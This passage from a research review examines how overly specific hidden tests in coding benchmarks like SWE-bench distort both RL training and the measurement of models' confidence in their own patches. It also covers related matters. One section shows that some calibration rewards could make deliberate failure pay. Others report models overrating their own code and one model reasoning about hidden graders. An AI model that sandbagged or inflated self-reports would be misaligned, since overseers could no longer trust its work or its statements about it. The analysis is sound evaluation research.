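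Nearly all of that would come from the 117 flagged tasks, which are less than a quarter of the total. Newly passing patches make up 38% of the results on those tasks. The systems originally passed them about 1,080 times. If all those passes and all 1,331 newly passing patches are correct, the original tests accepted about 45% of the correct patches (1,080 / (1,080 + 1,331)). If only half the newly passing patches are correct, the rate was 62%. Both rates are far too low to score a model fairly on its judgment of whether its code works.

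Across the whole benchmark, tests may accept incorrect patches more often than they reject correct ones. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a method that adds stronger tests and rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from 30 top systems. At that rate, stronger tests would reject enough of the 11,162 passes to change about 15% of all results, compared with at most 8.9% for the newly passing patches. A truthful model might then look slightly underconfident on average but badly overconfident on the flagged tasks. The comparison is rough, because SWE-ABS may have used a different set of 30 systems and some of its added tests may themselves be too specific.

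### Other automated auditors

Several other auditors exist, but Aggarwal and Hu did not run any of them on their tasks. Oliva and colleagues built SPICE to reproduce the ratings from OpenAI's 2024 screening. ExLabel, the tool in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, has the same aim but also draws on lessons from tasks people have already rated. PAIChecker, by Wang and colleagues, checks for mismatches between an issue and the pull request that resolved it. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Auto Benchmark Audit to search 168 benchmarks for many kinds of faults.

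| Tool | What it reads | What its builders compared it with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | The issue alone for clarity; the issue, tests, reference fix and a map of the repository for test quality | Majority ratings by OpenAI's annotators on 110 tasks | 87.3% agreement on clarity, 68.5% on tests |
| ExLabel | The issue, tests, reference fix and lessons from earlier ratings | Unanimous human ratings | With GPT-5.6 Luna, caught 52 of 56 faulty Python test suites and wrongly flagged 23 of 109 sound ones |
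| PAIChecker | The issue and pull request with their discussions, related pull requests and the code | Human labels for 2,738 tasks | Up to 92% accuracy |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | The task's files and sometimes records of agents' attempts | Faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed | Found 14 of 21 |

(The counts for ExLabel follow from its published scores.)

In the full 2024 data, probably only 12–14% of issues were ones that most of their annotators found unclear. If the 110 tasks were similar, a tool that called every issue clear would have roughly matched SPICE's 87.3% on clarity. Approving all the tests would have scored about 62%, not far below SPICE's 68.5%. When Oliva and colleagues reviewed 48 of SPICE's verdicts by hand, they agreed with 93.5% of those on clarity but only 60% of those on tests. They noticed that SPICE tended to be too strict and sometimes rejected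 simple, valid tests.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* independently found the same tendency when it ran SPICE with GPT-5.6 Luna on the 165 Python tasks it used for ExLabel. The published scores imply that SPICE caught 50 of the 56 faulty test suites (89%) and wrongly flagged 26 of the 109 sound ones (24%). In seven other programming languages, it wrongly flagged 47.6% of the sound suites. Aggarwal and Hu's judges also caught 89% of faulty tasks but flagged only 4% of sound ones. Their sound tasks were probably easier to recognise because nearly every top system had solved them, so the gap may exaggerate the difference between the tools.

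More access to the repository did not necessarily help. In the same comparison, Codex and Claude Code, two coding agents that could explore the repository freely, caught only 17 and 11 of the 56 faulty test suites when running GPT-5.6 Luna. In django-15869, where the tests require the exact text of a deprecation warning, both agents found that Django's other deprecation tests also check exact messages, and concluded that the requirement was legitimate. But a developer can't infer the wording of a new message from that convention. Aggarwal and Hu's judges can't look up conventions in the repository, which must cause some errors but also keeps them from being misled in this way.

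PAIChecker's best-known figure comes from a manual review, not from the tool. Wang and colleagues read all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found a mismatch in 68 (13.6%). This figure and the judges' 23% measure different things, since in 30 of the 68 tasks the problem was that the pull request itself introduced a bug or left the fix incomplete. Wang and colleagues put only one task in the category for tests that require exact text missing from the issue, although django-16667, with its unexplained "0-0-0", seems to belong there too.

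The 92% accuracy comes from a separate test of PAIChecker on SWE-Gym, and accuracy was almost as high on a multilingual version of SWE-bench. The people who labelled those tasks used the tool's own categories, so the figure measures how well the tool applies them, not how often the tests reject correct code. Wang and colleagues also ran the tool on 200 open pull requests and reported 78 possible mismatches to the projects' developers. The developers replied to 17 and confirmed 16, but the lack of replies to the other 61 is hard to interpret.

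Auto Benchmark Audit was tested more independently, because the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 chose what to fix without seeing its findings. It also flagged pylint-4551 and sympy-18199, which OpenAI had already cited as examples of unreliable grading, although it was not given OpenAI's post. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues report major faults in 14.1% of coding benchmark tasks, but that figure includes missing software and unclear instructions as well as unfair tests.

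Running the tests can mislead an auditor. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* reports that when GPT-5.4 could run the grading software on its own solution, it tended to attribute failures to its code even when the benchmark was at fault. Gemini mostly avoided this mistake.

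## What training experiments show

The audits above mostly concern benchmarks, which developers use to measure finished models. To learn how unfair tests affect training, researchers have to audit a set of training tasks, train copies of a model on the original and the audited tasks, and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues did this with SWE-Gym, and two other teams have run similar experiments with weaker controls. In all three, the model earned reward only for its code and never had to say whether the code worked, so applying the results to self-assessment requires further argument.

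### An audit of SWE-Gym, one assertion at a time

Zhang and colleagues started with SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks and removed duplicates, tasks that wouldn't run and tasks with other defects, such as an empty description. They then had two language models from different families, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judge the tests of the remaining 2,001 tasks, each with its own coding agent. Both models read every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests alongside the description, the reference fix and the relevant code. Neither saw how often any model had solved the task, so a low success rate couldn't influence its judgment.

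If either family flagged an assertion as suspect, each family's agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the description but differed from the reference fix in the suspect detail, then ran the hidden tests on it. For example, if a test required a particular error message, the agent raised the right exception with other wording. A task counted as faulty if the tests rejected an alternative that its author judged a reasonable reading of the description. In 374 tasks, usually because the families' verdicts differed or were uncertain, each family also reviewed the other's fix and the two debated it. The debates cleared 171 of these tasks.

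The audit found 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks faulty (55%), near the top of the 19–61% range from OpenAI's 2024 screening of SWE-bench. In about half of the faulty tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the issue doesn't require. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each contributed to the faults in about a fifth of these tasks.

### How reliable the verdicts are

The verdicts still depend on a language model's judgment of whether each alternative fix was reasonable. In 810 of the faulty tasks, the two families independently wrote fixes that failed the same test. Of the alternative fixes, 98.3% passed all the pass-to-pass tests, and 92.1% also passed every fail-to-pass test that contained no suspected assertion, so the rejections rarely came from generally broken code.

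Two of the paper's authors then checked a sample of 75 assertions without AI assistance and without knowing the audit's verdicts. For each assertion, they judged whether the description or the repository settles what it checks. The audit had flagged 45 of the assertions, and both authors agreed that 33 of those check something left open. The other 30 came from tasks that the audit had kept. One author thought three of these check something left open, and the other thought only one does. These 30 were a demanding comparison because each was the assertion that the model's failed attempts had failed most often in its task.

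Both authors agreed with the audit on all 8 flagged assertions from tasks the model never solved, but on only 25 of 37 (68%) from tasks it sometimes solved. The audit's verdicts are therefore less certain for the sometimes-solved tasks, which have more influence on training.

Missed faults are less of a concern. When Zhang and colleagues put 79 cleared tasks through the full procedure, they found one fault that both model families confirmed and another that only one family upheld. Running the code also changed few verdicts. Claude's initial ratings agreed with the final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT's on 95%.

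### Most unsolved tasks had unfair tests

Zhang and colleagues measured each task's difficulty by having the base model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempt it eight times before training. They then drew 512 original tasks as a training set. The model had never solved 77 of them and had solved the other 435 in some attempts but not all.

Of the 77 never-solved tasks, 57 (74%) had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 85 of the 435 sometimes-solved tasks (20%). These counts leave out tasks whose descriptions could be repaired. Including them raises the shares to 83% and 28%.

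The difference also appears in the human labels that Wang and colleagues collected for PAIChecker, so it doesn't depend on the language models' verdicts. In those labels, 61% of never-solved tasks and 21% of sometimes-solved ones have tests or patches that go beyond the issue. Among tasks with a single fail-to-pass test, the shares are 62% and 12%, so the difference doesn't arise only because tasks with many tests are harder to pass and more likely to contain an unfair test.

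Eight attempts may have been too few for the model to solve some tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore returned to the pool their set came from and gave the model 16 more attempts at each never-solved task, with a larger budget. Of the tasks it still did not solve, 79% were faulty, compared with 34% of those it solved at least once. A pass rate of zero is more likely to mean an unfair test than a hard problem, at least for this model and collection.

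### Adding the missing requirement

If missing information causes the failures, supplying it should raise the pass rate. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a short list of requirements to append to each description, and the tests stayed the same in all but one task. An automatic check made sure the additions named no file paths or private functions. Language models then checked that each requirement matched a suspected assertion and didn't give away the solution. Each amended task then went through the whole audit again.

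Of 588 tasks, 184 passed all these checks. Another 471 did not reach the checks because no change to the description could have repaired them, often because a test calls a private function.

Zhang and colleagues measured the model's success on 154 tasks before and after repair. On average, it succeeded in 2.1 more of its eight attempts at a task after the repair. The average didn't change on 92 unchanged tasks that they measured twice. One of the largest gains was on moto-4846, where the number of successful attempts rose from zero to seven.

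These gains are good evidence that missing details caused some of the model's earlier failures. They don't show that all of those failures were correct code, because an added requirement can also help a model find the solution. In dvc-4005, it helped by naming the method to repair.

### Why some faulty tasks teach almost nothing

A faulty task harms training only if the algorithm learns something from it. GRPO compares the reward *rᵢ* of each attempt with the average for the group of attempts at the same task:

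*Aᵢ* = *rᵢ* − mean(*r*).

*Aᵢ* is the attempt's advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so the two that pass have an advantage of 0.75 and the six that fail have an advantage of −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

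*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) explains that the original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Zhang and colleagues used a variant without this division. They trained the model three times on the 512 original tasks. This produced 3,840 groups, of which 2,365 were informative.

| | Tasks | Share of tasks | Informative groups | Share of informative groups |
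|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, never solved before training | 57 | 11.1% | 21 | 0.9% |
| Faulty, sometimes solved | 85 | 16.6% | 461 | 19.5% |
| All others | 370 | 72.3% | 1,883 | 79.6% |

The never-solved faulty tasks took up about a ninth of the training effort and had almost no effect. The model's attempts at them still passed only 0.8% of the time during training, compared with 7.6% for the never-solved tasks that the audit had kept.

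Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves to save computing time. On this training set, dropping them would remove 40% of the faulty tasks but only 4% of the informative groups that come from faulty tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested such a filter by replacing the 77 never-solved tasks with sometimes-solved ones. The share of groups in which every attempt failed fell from 20.7% to 8.3%, but sometimes-solved faulty tasks still supplied 19.9% of the informative groups.

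*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a model with 4 billion parameters trained on another collection, R2E-Gym. Early in training, 51.6% of the model's attempts were in groups where every attempt received the same reward. The team retired any task on which all attempts had failed three times in a row. Without this rule, average accuracy differed by less than a point, which is within the noise.

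The 19.5% is the share of informative groups that come from faulty tasks, but not all of these groups mislead training, because an attempt at a faulty task can also fail because its code is wrong. To separate the two causes, Zhang and colleagues disabled the suspected assertions and reran the tests on failed attempts, which was possible for 20 of the sometimes-solved faulty tasks. On those tasks, 30% of the failed attempts now passed, and 26 of the 49 informative groups contained at least one such attempt.

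If that proportion holds for the other tasks, about 10% of all informative groups penalised an attempt only because it failed an unfair assertion. The figure is about 6% if we count only the faults that both model families confirmed. Both estimates could be too high, because some attempts that passed the reduced tests may still be wrong.

### What an unfair test rewards

All eight attempts in the pandas-53409 group described earlier added the requested warning, but only the two that used pandas's own sentence passed. Those two had an advantage of 0.75. The four that failed only because of their wording had an advantage of −0.25, the same as the two with other failures.

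If the test had accepted any clear warning and the four attempts had passed, the group's average would have been 0.75 and their advantage +0.25. The unfair assertion therefore made the algorithm discourage attempts it should have encouraged.

The task came up six times in the two training runs with detailed records, for a total of 48 attempts. The tests accepted 8, and another 15 failed only the test for the warning. When Zhang and colleagues removed the check on the message, 11 of those 15 passed.

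The issue in moto-5137 asks for paginated results from the function that lists accounts, but a hidden test also requires them from a second function, which lists organisational units. The model had never solved this task before training. Over five groups in training, 30 of its 40 attempts failed only the test for the second function. Every attempt failed in four of the groups, so the model learned nothing from them. In the fifth, one attempt also changed the second function and passed. It received an advantage of 0.875, so the only group that affected training rewarded the model for going beyond the request.

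### Do audited tasks train a better model?

Zhang and colleagues compared four training sets of 512 tasks. The first was the original set, and the second replaced its never-solved tasks to imitate a pass-rate filter. The third consisted of audited tasks with about the same mix of difficulty as the original, and the fourth added stricter tests to the audited tasks. They trained the same base model on each set three times, using different random seeds. The trained models then attempted 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 638 from the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. The table gives the average share of attempts that passed.

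| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Average gain over the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 points |
| Original tasks with pass-rate filter | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 points |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 points |
| Audited tasks with stricter tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | 4.5 points |

Training on audited tasks beat training on original ones by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. On each benchmark, the best run on original tasks beat the worst run on audited tasks, but averaged over both benchmarks, each of the three runs on audited tasks gained more than any of the three on original tasks. If the two sets of tasks were equally good, chance would produce that ordering once in 20 experiments, so the evidence is encouraging but not overwhelming.

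The result for the pass-rate filter is weaker. One of its three runs ended 5.7 points below the base model on SWE-Bench Pro. Without that run, the filter's average gain would be 2.3 points, more than the original set's 1.4 but less than the audited set's 3.9.

The difference between the original and audited sets appeared late in training. On a separate development set, models trained on the original tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while those trained on the audited tasks finished at 53.0%. The decline could reflect a model gradually learning the quirks of unfair tests, but late declines can have other causes. When Liu and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model on carefully filtered tasks, its score on SWE-bench Verified still fell 8.6 points in the 200 steps after its peak. They found that the model was forgetting how to solve tasks it had mastered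 and no longer practised.

### What else could explain the gain

The original and audited sets share 314 tasks. The audit removed 156 of the 198 tasks found only in the original set, and other tasks took their place. Only 42 audited tasks had a repaired description. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about removing faulty tasks than about repairing them.

Both sets had 77 tasks that the base model had never solved. Most of those in the original set were practically impossible, while in the audited set a correct fix could pass. The never-solved tasks supplied 6.9% of the informative groups in the audited set and 2.6% in the original. The models trained on the audited set may have improved because they had more hard problems to learn from, not because they avoided learning from wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations with these runs. Having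 more informative groups isn't enough on its own, since the set with the pass-rate filter had the most and produced the smallest gain.

The audited tasks also had somewhat longer descriptions and typically one fail-to-pass test instead of two, so they may simply have been clearer. The study covers only one base model and one short training schedule.

The benchmarks used for the comparison contain unfair tests too. A model that had learned to imitate incidental details of upstream projects might pass more of those tests, which would hide some of the harm. Zhang and colleagues assume that such errors affect all the training sets equally.

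Even the audited labels often mark wrong code as correct. On the audited tasks, at least 26% of the distinct submissions that passed the tests were wrong, meaning that both model families rejected them and a script demonstrated a regression. The stricter tests covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the wrong submissions in a sample from training. They made no detectable difference to the benchmark scores, but the benchmark's tests also let wrong code through. A trainer who used the audited set to score self-assessments would still reward many false claims that the code works.

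### Two experiments with weaker controls

The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, built a judge that explores each task's repository and checks whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. One of the paper's examples of a bad task is described only as "do-while loop", but its tests also require support for an unrelated operator. In another, the hidden test expects an output message with a spelling mistake.

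The team compared the judge with human labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of its positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. When the judge had the reference fix, it scored 91 out of 100 for clarity and 81 for whether the tests match. Judging whether the tests match is harder because it requires working out what the tests cover.

The Qwen Team also found that tasks an earlier Qwen model never solved were much more likely to be low quality, which agrees with the SWE-Gym audit. It then trained an internal model with and without the judge's filter. The filtered run did better on SWE-Bench Pro and on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The report doesn't include repeated runs or a comparison set matched for difficulty, so chance or easier tasks could account for some of the gain. The filter also removes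 vague instructions and irrelevant tests, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from removing tests that reject correct code.

Liu and colleagues audited 17,861 tasks from three collections. For each task, an agent wrote plausible but wrong fixes and correct fixes that differed from the reference, then scored them with the software that computes the training reward. The agent judged the tests too strict in 17.6% of tasks and too loose in 30.0%.

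One overly strict test checks a fix to a program whose help text omitted an option. The agent added the option, and the help text displayed it correctly. But the fix scored zero because the test requires `usage()` to return the text, and the existing function prints it instead.

The agent rewrote the issue instead of rejecting the task if the missing requirement concerned something users would notice. In cookiecutter-964, a user complained that a failed script could delete existing files. The tests also require the files to survive a different kind of failure, so a fix for only the reported case gets no credit. The rewritten issue covers both failures. The agent rewrote 1,233 issues in this way. The tests demanded something unstated in 24.5% of tasks, counting both these and the ones the agent rejected as too strict.

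This is less than half of the 55% in SWE-Gym, but the audits aren't directly comparable. Liu and colleagues gave each task a single verdict, so tests they called too loose could also be too strict. They also used only one model, whereas a flag from either of two model families triggered the SWE-Gym procedure. The collections also differ, with overly strict tests in 23% of tasks from SWE-rebench V2 but only 8% of those from R2E-Gym.

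Liu and colleagues compared training on 7,500 tasks that had passed the audit with training on 7,500 control tasks from the same collections. Training on the tasks that passed produced better scores on SWE-bench Verified at all five comparison points. But all except 657 of the control tasks had failed the audit, so the control set was much worse than an ordinary unfiltered collection. Tasks were rejected more often for loose tests than for strict ones, and the two sets weren't matched for difficulty. Most of the paper's comparisons also rely on a single run each.

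The same paper has one better-controlled comparison of the effect of false positives. Liu and colleagues trained on 4,889 tasks with loose tests and on the same tasks with strengthened tests. The model reached 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps with the strengthened tests, but never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps with the original ones. Because the tasks were identical, task selection can't explain the difference. The result suggests that wrong labels can harm a coding model, but nobody has yet reported an equally direct comparison for tests that are too strict.

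### From rewarding code to scoring self-assessments

None of these experiments trained or measured a model's self-assessment. The gains of 2.4 and 2.7 points are in solved tasks, so they don't measure how much unfair tests would distort a stated probability. Some of the findings still apply to self-assessment if a few further premises hold.

The labels would be the same, but faulty tasks on which no attempt passes would now affect training. Under the reward that Damani and colleagues proposed, a failed attempt with stated confidence *q* earns −*q*², so GRPO trains the model to state lower confidence even when the tests reject every attempt.

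A model can learn from such a group only if its stated confidence varies within the group, so a model that always states 90% would learn nothing. Damani and colleagues found that their training made a model's confidence more uniform across attempts that reach the same answer, so the model would learn less from these groups over time.

The original form of GRPO would amplify it again by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation. If four attempts state 90% and four state 88%, their advantages are only about −0.018 and +0.018, but the division turns these into −1 and +1. Even a trivial difference in confidence then strongly influences training when every attempt at a task fails.

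Experiments outside coding show that a model can learn from groups in which every attempt has the same outcome. Hathidara trained a model on recordings of an agent playing text games and using a simulated online shop. Each group of eight responses shared one recorded outcome, but the model still learned to state higher confidence on recordings that ended in success. In the shop, before training, a step from a successful recording had a 46% chance of getting higher confidence than a step from a failed one. Training raised this to 85%, but only to 56% without the reward for accurate confidence. The improvement was smaller in the two games, where output length and the step's position could predict success at least as well as the model's confidence.

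Bereket and Leskovec trained models to predict outcomes that are partly random, such as whether disrupting a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. All the predictions in a group faced the same observed outcome. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was about 4 percentage points without the division by the standard deviation and 29 points with it, because the predictions moved towards 0% or 100%. The same distortion might not appear in coding tasks, because the experiment used a logarithmic reward and because attempts at a coding task can have different outcomes within a group. If it did, a model might state almost no confidence on tasks where its code passes 40% of the time.

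Low confidence on a never-solved task is a mistake only if the code was correct. The tests with the suspected assertions disabled give a rough estimate of how often it was. The published totals imply that 115 of 349 failed attempts (33%) on nine never-solved faulty tasks passed these reduced tests. A well-calibrated average confidence on those tasks might therefore be around one third, whereas training on the labels would push it towards zero. The estimate rests on few tasks, and passing the reduced tests doesn't prove that code is correct. Results also vary widely between tasks. In moto-5137, three quarters of the attempts failed only the test for the second function.

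The model must also be able to recognise tasks with unfair tests if it is to lower its confidence only on them. Otherwise, the penalty will lower its confidence on sound tasks too. When Hathidara trained an agent as it played games, the agent learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it had more trouble telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. The first kind of learning would let a model pick out tasks with unfair tests, though the failures in those games were real.

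On sometimes-solved tasks, scoring confidence could strengthen the pressure to imitate the reference fix. If all attempts in a group state the same confidence *q*, a pass earns

[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (−*q*²) = 2*q*

more than a failure, whereas the difference is 1 when only the code counts. At a confidence of 90%, the two attempts that reproduced pandas's sentence would have had an advantage of 1.35 instead of 0.75, and the others −0.45 instead of −0.25.

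The weight on the confidence score matters too. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, examined rewards equal to correctness minus *k* times the Brier score. They proved that a model has no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose if *k* is at most 1, but may have one if *k* is larger. Their analysis assumes that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers and that the reward identifies them. With hidden tests, the relevant probability is the chance *p* of passing, and an honest attempt has an expected reward of

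*p* − *kp*(1 − *p*).

For *k* = 2, this is negative whenever *p* is below one half. Correct code with a 40% chance of passing would score −0.08 on average, while an empty submission with 0% stated confidence would score 0. Overly specific tests lower *p*, so deliberate failure would score better than correct code on more tasks.

A pass-rate filter would help more with training confidence than with training code. Every group can provide a training signal for confidence, and faulty tasks make up 27.7% of the original training set. Dropping the never-solved tasks would remove 40% of the groups on faulty tasks, not just 4% of the informative ones. Discarding every group whose code rewards are equal, as Liu and colleagues did on R2E-Gym, would have much the same effect. But either method would also discard hard tasks with fair tests, which a model needs in order to learn to say truthfully that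 its code doesn't work.

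## What models' forecasts and reasoning show

None of the training experiments involved asking a model whether its code worked. Other researchers have asked models this, without training them on their answers, and compared the forecasts with the results of hidden tests, so any fault in the tests also affects the comparison.

### Forecasts for 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models each attempt 100 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it and after the patch was complete. This agent could read the repository but could not change it or see the test results. For the last estimate, the researchers used two versions of the instructions, one to review the patch and the other to look for bugs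 first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions that passed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Gap before the work | +35 | +77 | +37 |
| Gap after the work | +39 | +55 | +34 |
| Gap after the work, hunting for bugs | +26 | +40 | +20 |

(Each gap is the average forecast minus the pass rate, in percentage points. The gaps come from unrounded figures.)

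Forecasts fell as the work went on. Claude's average was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, which is below its pass rate. But the drop didn't help predict which attempts would pass, since the average forecasts for passing and failing attempts stayed within about five points of each other.

The final forecasts didn't separate passing submissions from failing ones well either. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing submission has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failing one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. After the work, it was 0.58 for GPT, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini. Before the work, when there was no patch to look at, it was higher for all three (0.62, 0.64 and 0.53). These differences could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for GPT's 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

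The bug-hunting reviewer sometimes found a real fault. In an OpenLibrary task, a patch added one identifier to a list of search fields. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of passing. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later step would still leave the field out of the response and gave it 25%. The patch failed. Bug hunting raised AUROC to 0.64 for Claude and 0.57 for Gemini. It did not raise AUROC for GPT (0.55), whose forecasts fell by about as much on passing submissions (11 points) as on failing ones (12 points).

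Kaddour and colleagues found that, for GPT, a statistical correction called Platt scaling worked better than new instructions. It reduced the expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug hunting. But Platt scaling fits forecasts to test results, so it has the same weakness as training on those results.

### How much of the gap could be faulty labels

Five months later, OpenAI's reviewers judged about 30% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks broken. Neither Kaddour and colleagues nor OpenAI worked out what this means for the forecasts, but combining their figures gives a rough limit.

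Suppose that 30 of the 100 tasks were broken, and that on each of them the tests rejected a correct fix from every model. Suppose also that no wrong code passed. Then 65% of GPT's submissions, 52% of Gemini's and 57% of Claude's were correct. Measured overconfidence includes the share of submissions that are correct but rejected, so each model's actual overconfidence would be 30 points lower than measured.

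| Gap in the extreme case | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | +5 | +47 | +7 |
| After the work | +9 | +25 | +4 |
| After the work, hunting for bugs | −4 | +10 | −10 |

GPT and Claude would then be fairly well calibrated after the work. With the engineers' higher count of 34% broken tasks, Claude's gap would disappear. Gemini would still be clearly overconfident, especially before the work, when its forecasts averaged 99%.

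The benefit of hunting for bugs would also be in doubt, because the hunting would leave Claude 10 points underconfident instead of 4 points overconfident. Claude's average forecast of 17% late in the work would be 40 points too low instead of 10.

The real correction must be a good deal smaller:

- Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient. Without them, the share of broken tasks is about 24%.
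- Models pass some broken tasks, and a pass leaves no rejected fix to count.
- A submission that fails an unfair test may be wrong as well. In Faros AI's review, the 35 rejected submissions that looked valid were only 7% of the total.
- Tests also accept wrong code, which works in the opposite direction.

A correction of 7 points would leave gaps of 32 points for GPT, 48 for Gemini and 27 for Claude. If a fifth of the passing submissions were wrong, as SWE-ABS found on SWE-bench Verified, that would add back 7 points for GPT, 4 for Gemini and 5 for Claude. The two kinds of error would then nearly cancel, leaving the published gaps about right. This estimate is imprecise because it uses rates from other models and another benchmark, but it makes it unlikely that faulty labels explain most of the overconfidence.

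Kaddour and colleagues also report that 62% of forecasts for failing submissions were 70% or higher, while only 11% of forecasts for passing submissions were below 30%. Correct code that fails the tests inflates the 62% figure, because a confident forecast for such code was right.

It lowers the AUROC too. In the extreme case, 30 of GPT's 65 failures would be correct. A perfect judge of code would rate the 35 wrong submissions below every passing one, but would have no reason to rate the 30 correct ones any lower than the passing ones. Its AUROC would be

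(30 × 0.5 + 35 × 1) / 65 ≈ 0.77.

GPT's 0.58 is far below this. If its forecasts for correct code were the same whether the tests accepted or rejected the code, the same equation implies that they ranked correct code above wrong code 65% of the time, compared with 58% for Claude and 52% for Gemini. So the models' forecasts were poor at separating correct code from wrong code, even on the most generous assumption about the labels.

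### The exact key in the qutebrowser task

For all three models, forecasts made before the work had a higher AUROC than assessments made afterwards. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. Faulty labels could also contribute. Because the strictness of the tests depends on the task, a model that has read only the description may anticipate an unstated requirement, while one reviewing the patch concentrates on the code. The instructions may have reinforced this, since they asked beforehand for the chance of success and afterwards for the chance that the patch was correct. However, the differences in AUROC may be due to chance.

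One example is a task to make a new dark-mode option available in qutebrowser, a web browser built on the Chromium engine. Before starting, the agent gave itself a 45% chance of success and wrote that the biggest risk was "knowing exact Chromium key/enum for classifier without external reference". After reading the patch, it called the logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

The early forecast correctly identified a detail that the agent couldn't look up. It is less clear whether the label was wrong. If Chromium recognises the option only under one exact name, a patch with another name doesn't work, and the test correctly rejects it. In that case, the task differs from one that demands the exact wording of a warning, where other wordings serve the user equally well. If the test required a name that only qutebrowser's own code uses, the patch could have been correct. The forecast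 fits both possibilities, because "I may not know the required key" is a reason to doubt the code in the first case but only the test result in the second.

### Later studies use the same labels

In *Agentic Uncertainty*, the reviewing agent saw the patch as somebody else's work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote patches for SWE-bench tasks in a single step and rated their correctness from 0 to 10. They rated the same patch higher when it appeared in the conversation as their own earlier output than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Just telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect.

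This comparison doesn't need labels, because the patch is the same each time. Khullar and colleagues also report that the bias mostly inflates ratings of incorrect code, but that result does depend on labels, because they count a patch as correct if it passes the tests. The ratings separated passing from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when a model rated its own patch from an earlier turn, and 0.89 when it gave the rating in the same response as the patch.

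An AUROC of 0.99 suggests few false negatives. If a share *s* of the failing patches were correct and the rater couldn't tell them from passing ones, the AUROC could be at most 1 − *s*/2. An AUROC of 0.99 would then limit *s* to 2%. Perhaps patches written in one step usually fail for obvious reasons. The rater may also have recognised details that the tests require, since SWE-bench's tasks and solutions are public. In either case, the result is weak evidence about how often tests reject polished patches that are correct.

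*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that could let a model learn to forecast unfair tests without changing its weights. The method stores each past task with the model's stated confidence and the eventual result. For a new task, it retrieves the 50 most similar cases and calculates how often the model succeeded. It also shows the model some of this record, asks for a revised estimate, and averages that estimate with the success rate. In the paper's example, a model that states 0.9 confidence on certain tasks learns from the record that it gets them right six times out of ten.

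On SWE-bench Verified, the results come from the repositories' own tests, so "six times out of ten" means that six of ten submissions passed those tests. The method adjusts its measure of similarity so that tasks count as similar when they fail for the same reasons, which could include a test that requires unstated wording. The model also writes itself a lesson after each result, and if the tests rejected correct code, it would attribute the failure to the code.

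A model's confidence helps predict test results. On agent tasks, withholding the 10% of submissions with the lowest confidence raised the success rate of the rest by up to 8.7 points. If the labels are faulty, however, some of the withheld submissions could be correct code for tasks with strict tests.

### Guessing, inferring and remembering

A model that passes an overly specific test has matched a detail that its instructions didn't specify. It may have made a lucky or sensible guess, inferred the detail from the repository, or memorized it during training.

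In the reasoning that OpenAI published for django-14725, GPT-5.2 recalled the unstated parameter `edit_only` and then noted that the repository was a development version of Django 4.1. It reasoned that the parameter might not exist there yet and decided to add it. The next sentence was "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

The model recalled the parameter's name and approximate version from memory, and inferred from the state of the repository that Django had not yet made the change. The remark about hidden tests shows that the model was thinking about the grader, but not that it would otherwise have left the parameter out, because remembering Django's later design is reason enough to copy it.

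This was one of the 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. OpenAI treats these successes as a sign that the model had seen the solutions in training. The model's reasoning for django-14725 supports that, but OpenAI didn't publish its reasoning for the other tasks. The model could have solved some of those by guessing. OpenAI says a model might think of the name `get_annotation`, which the tests for pylint-4551 import.

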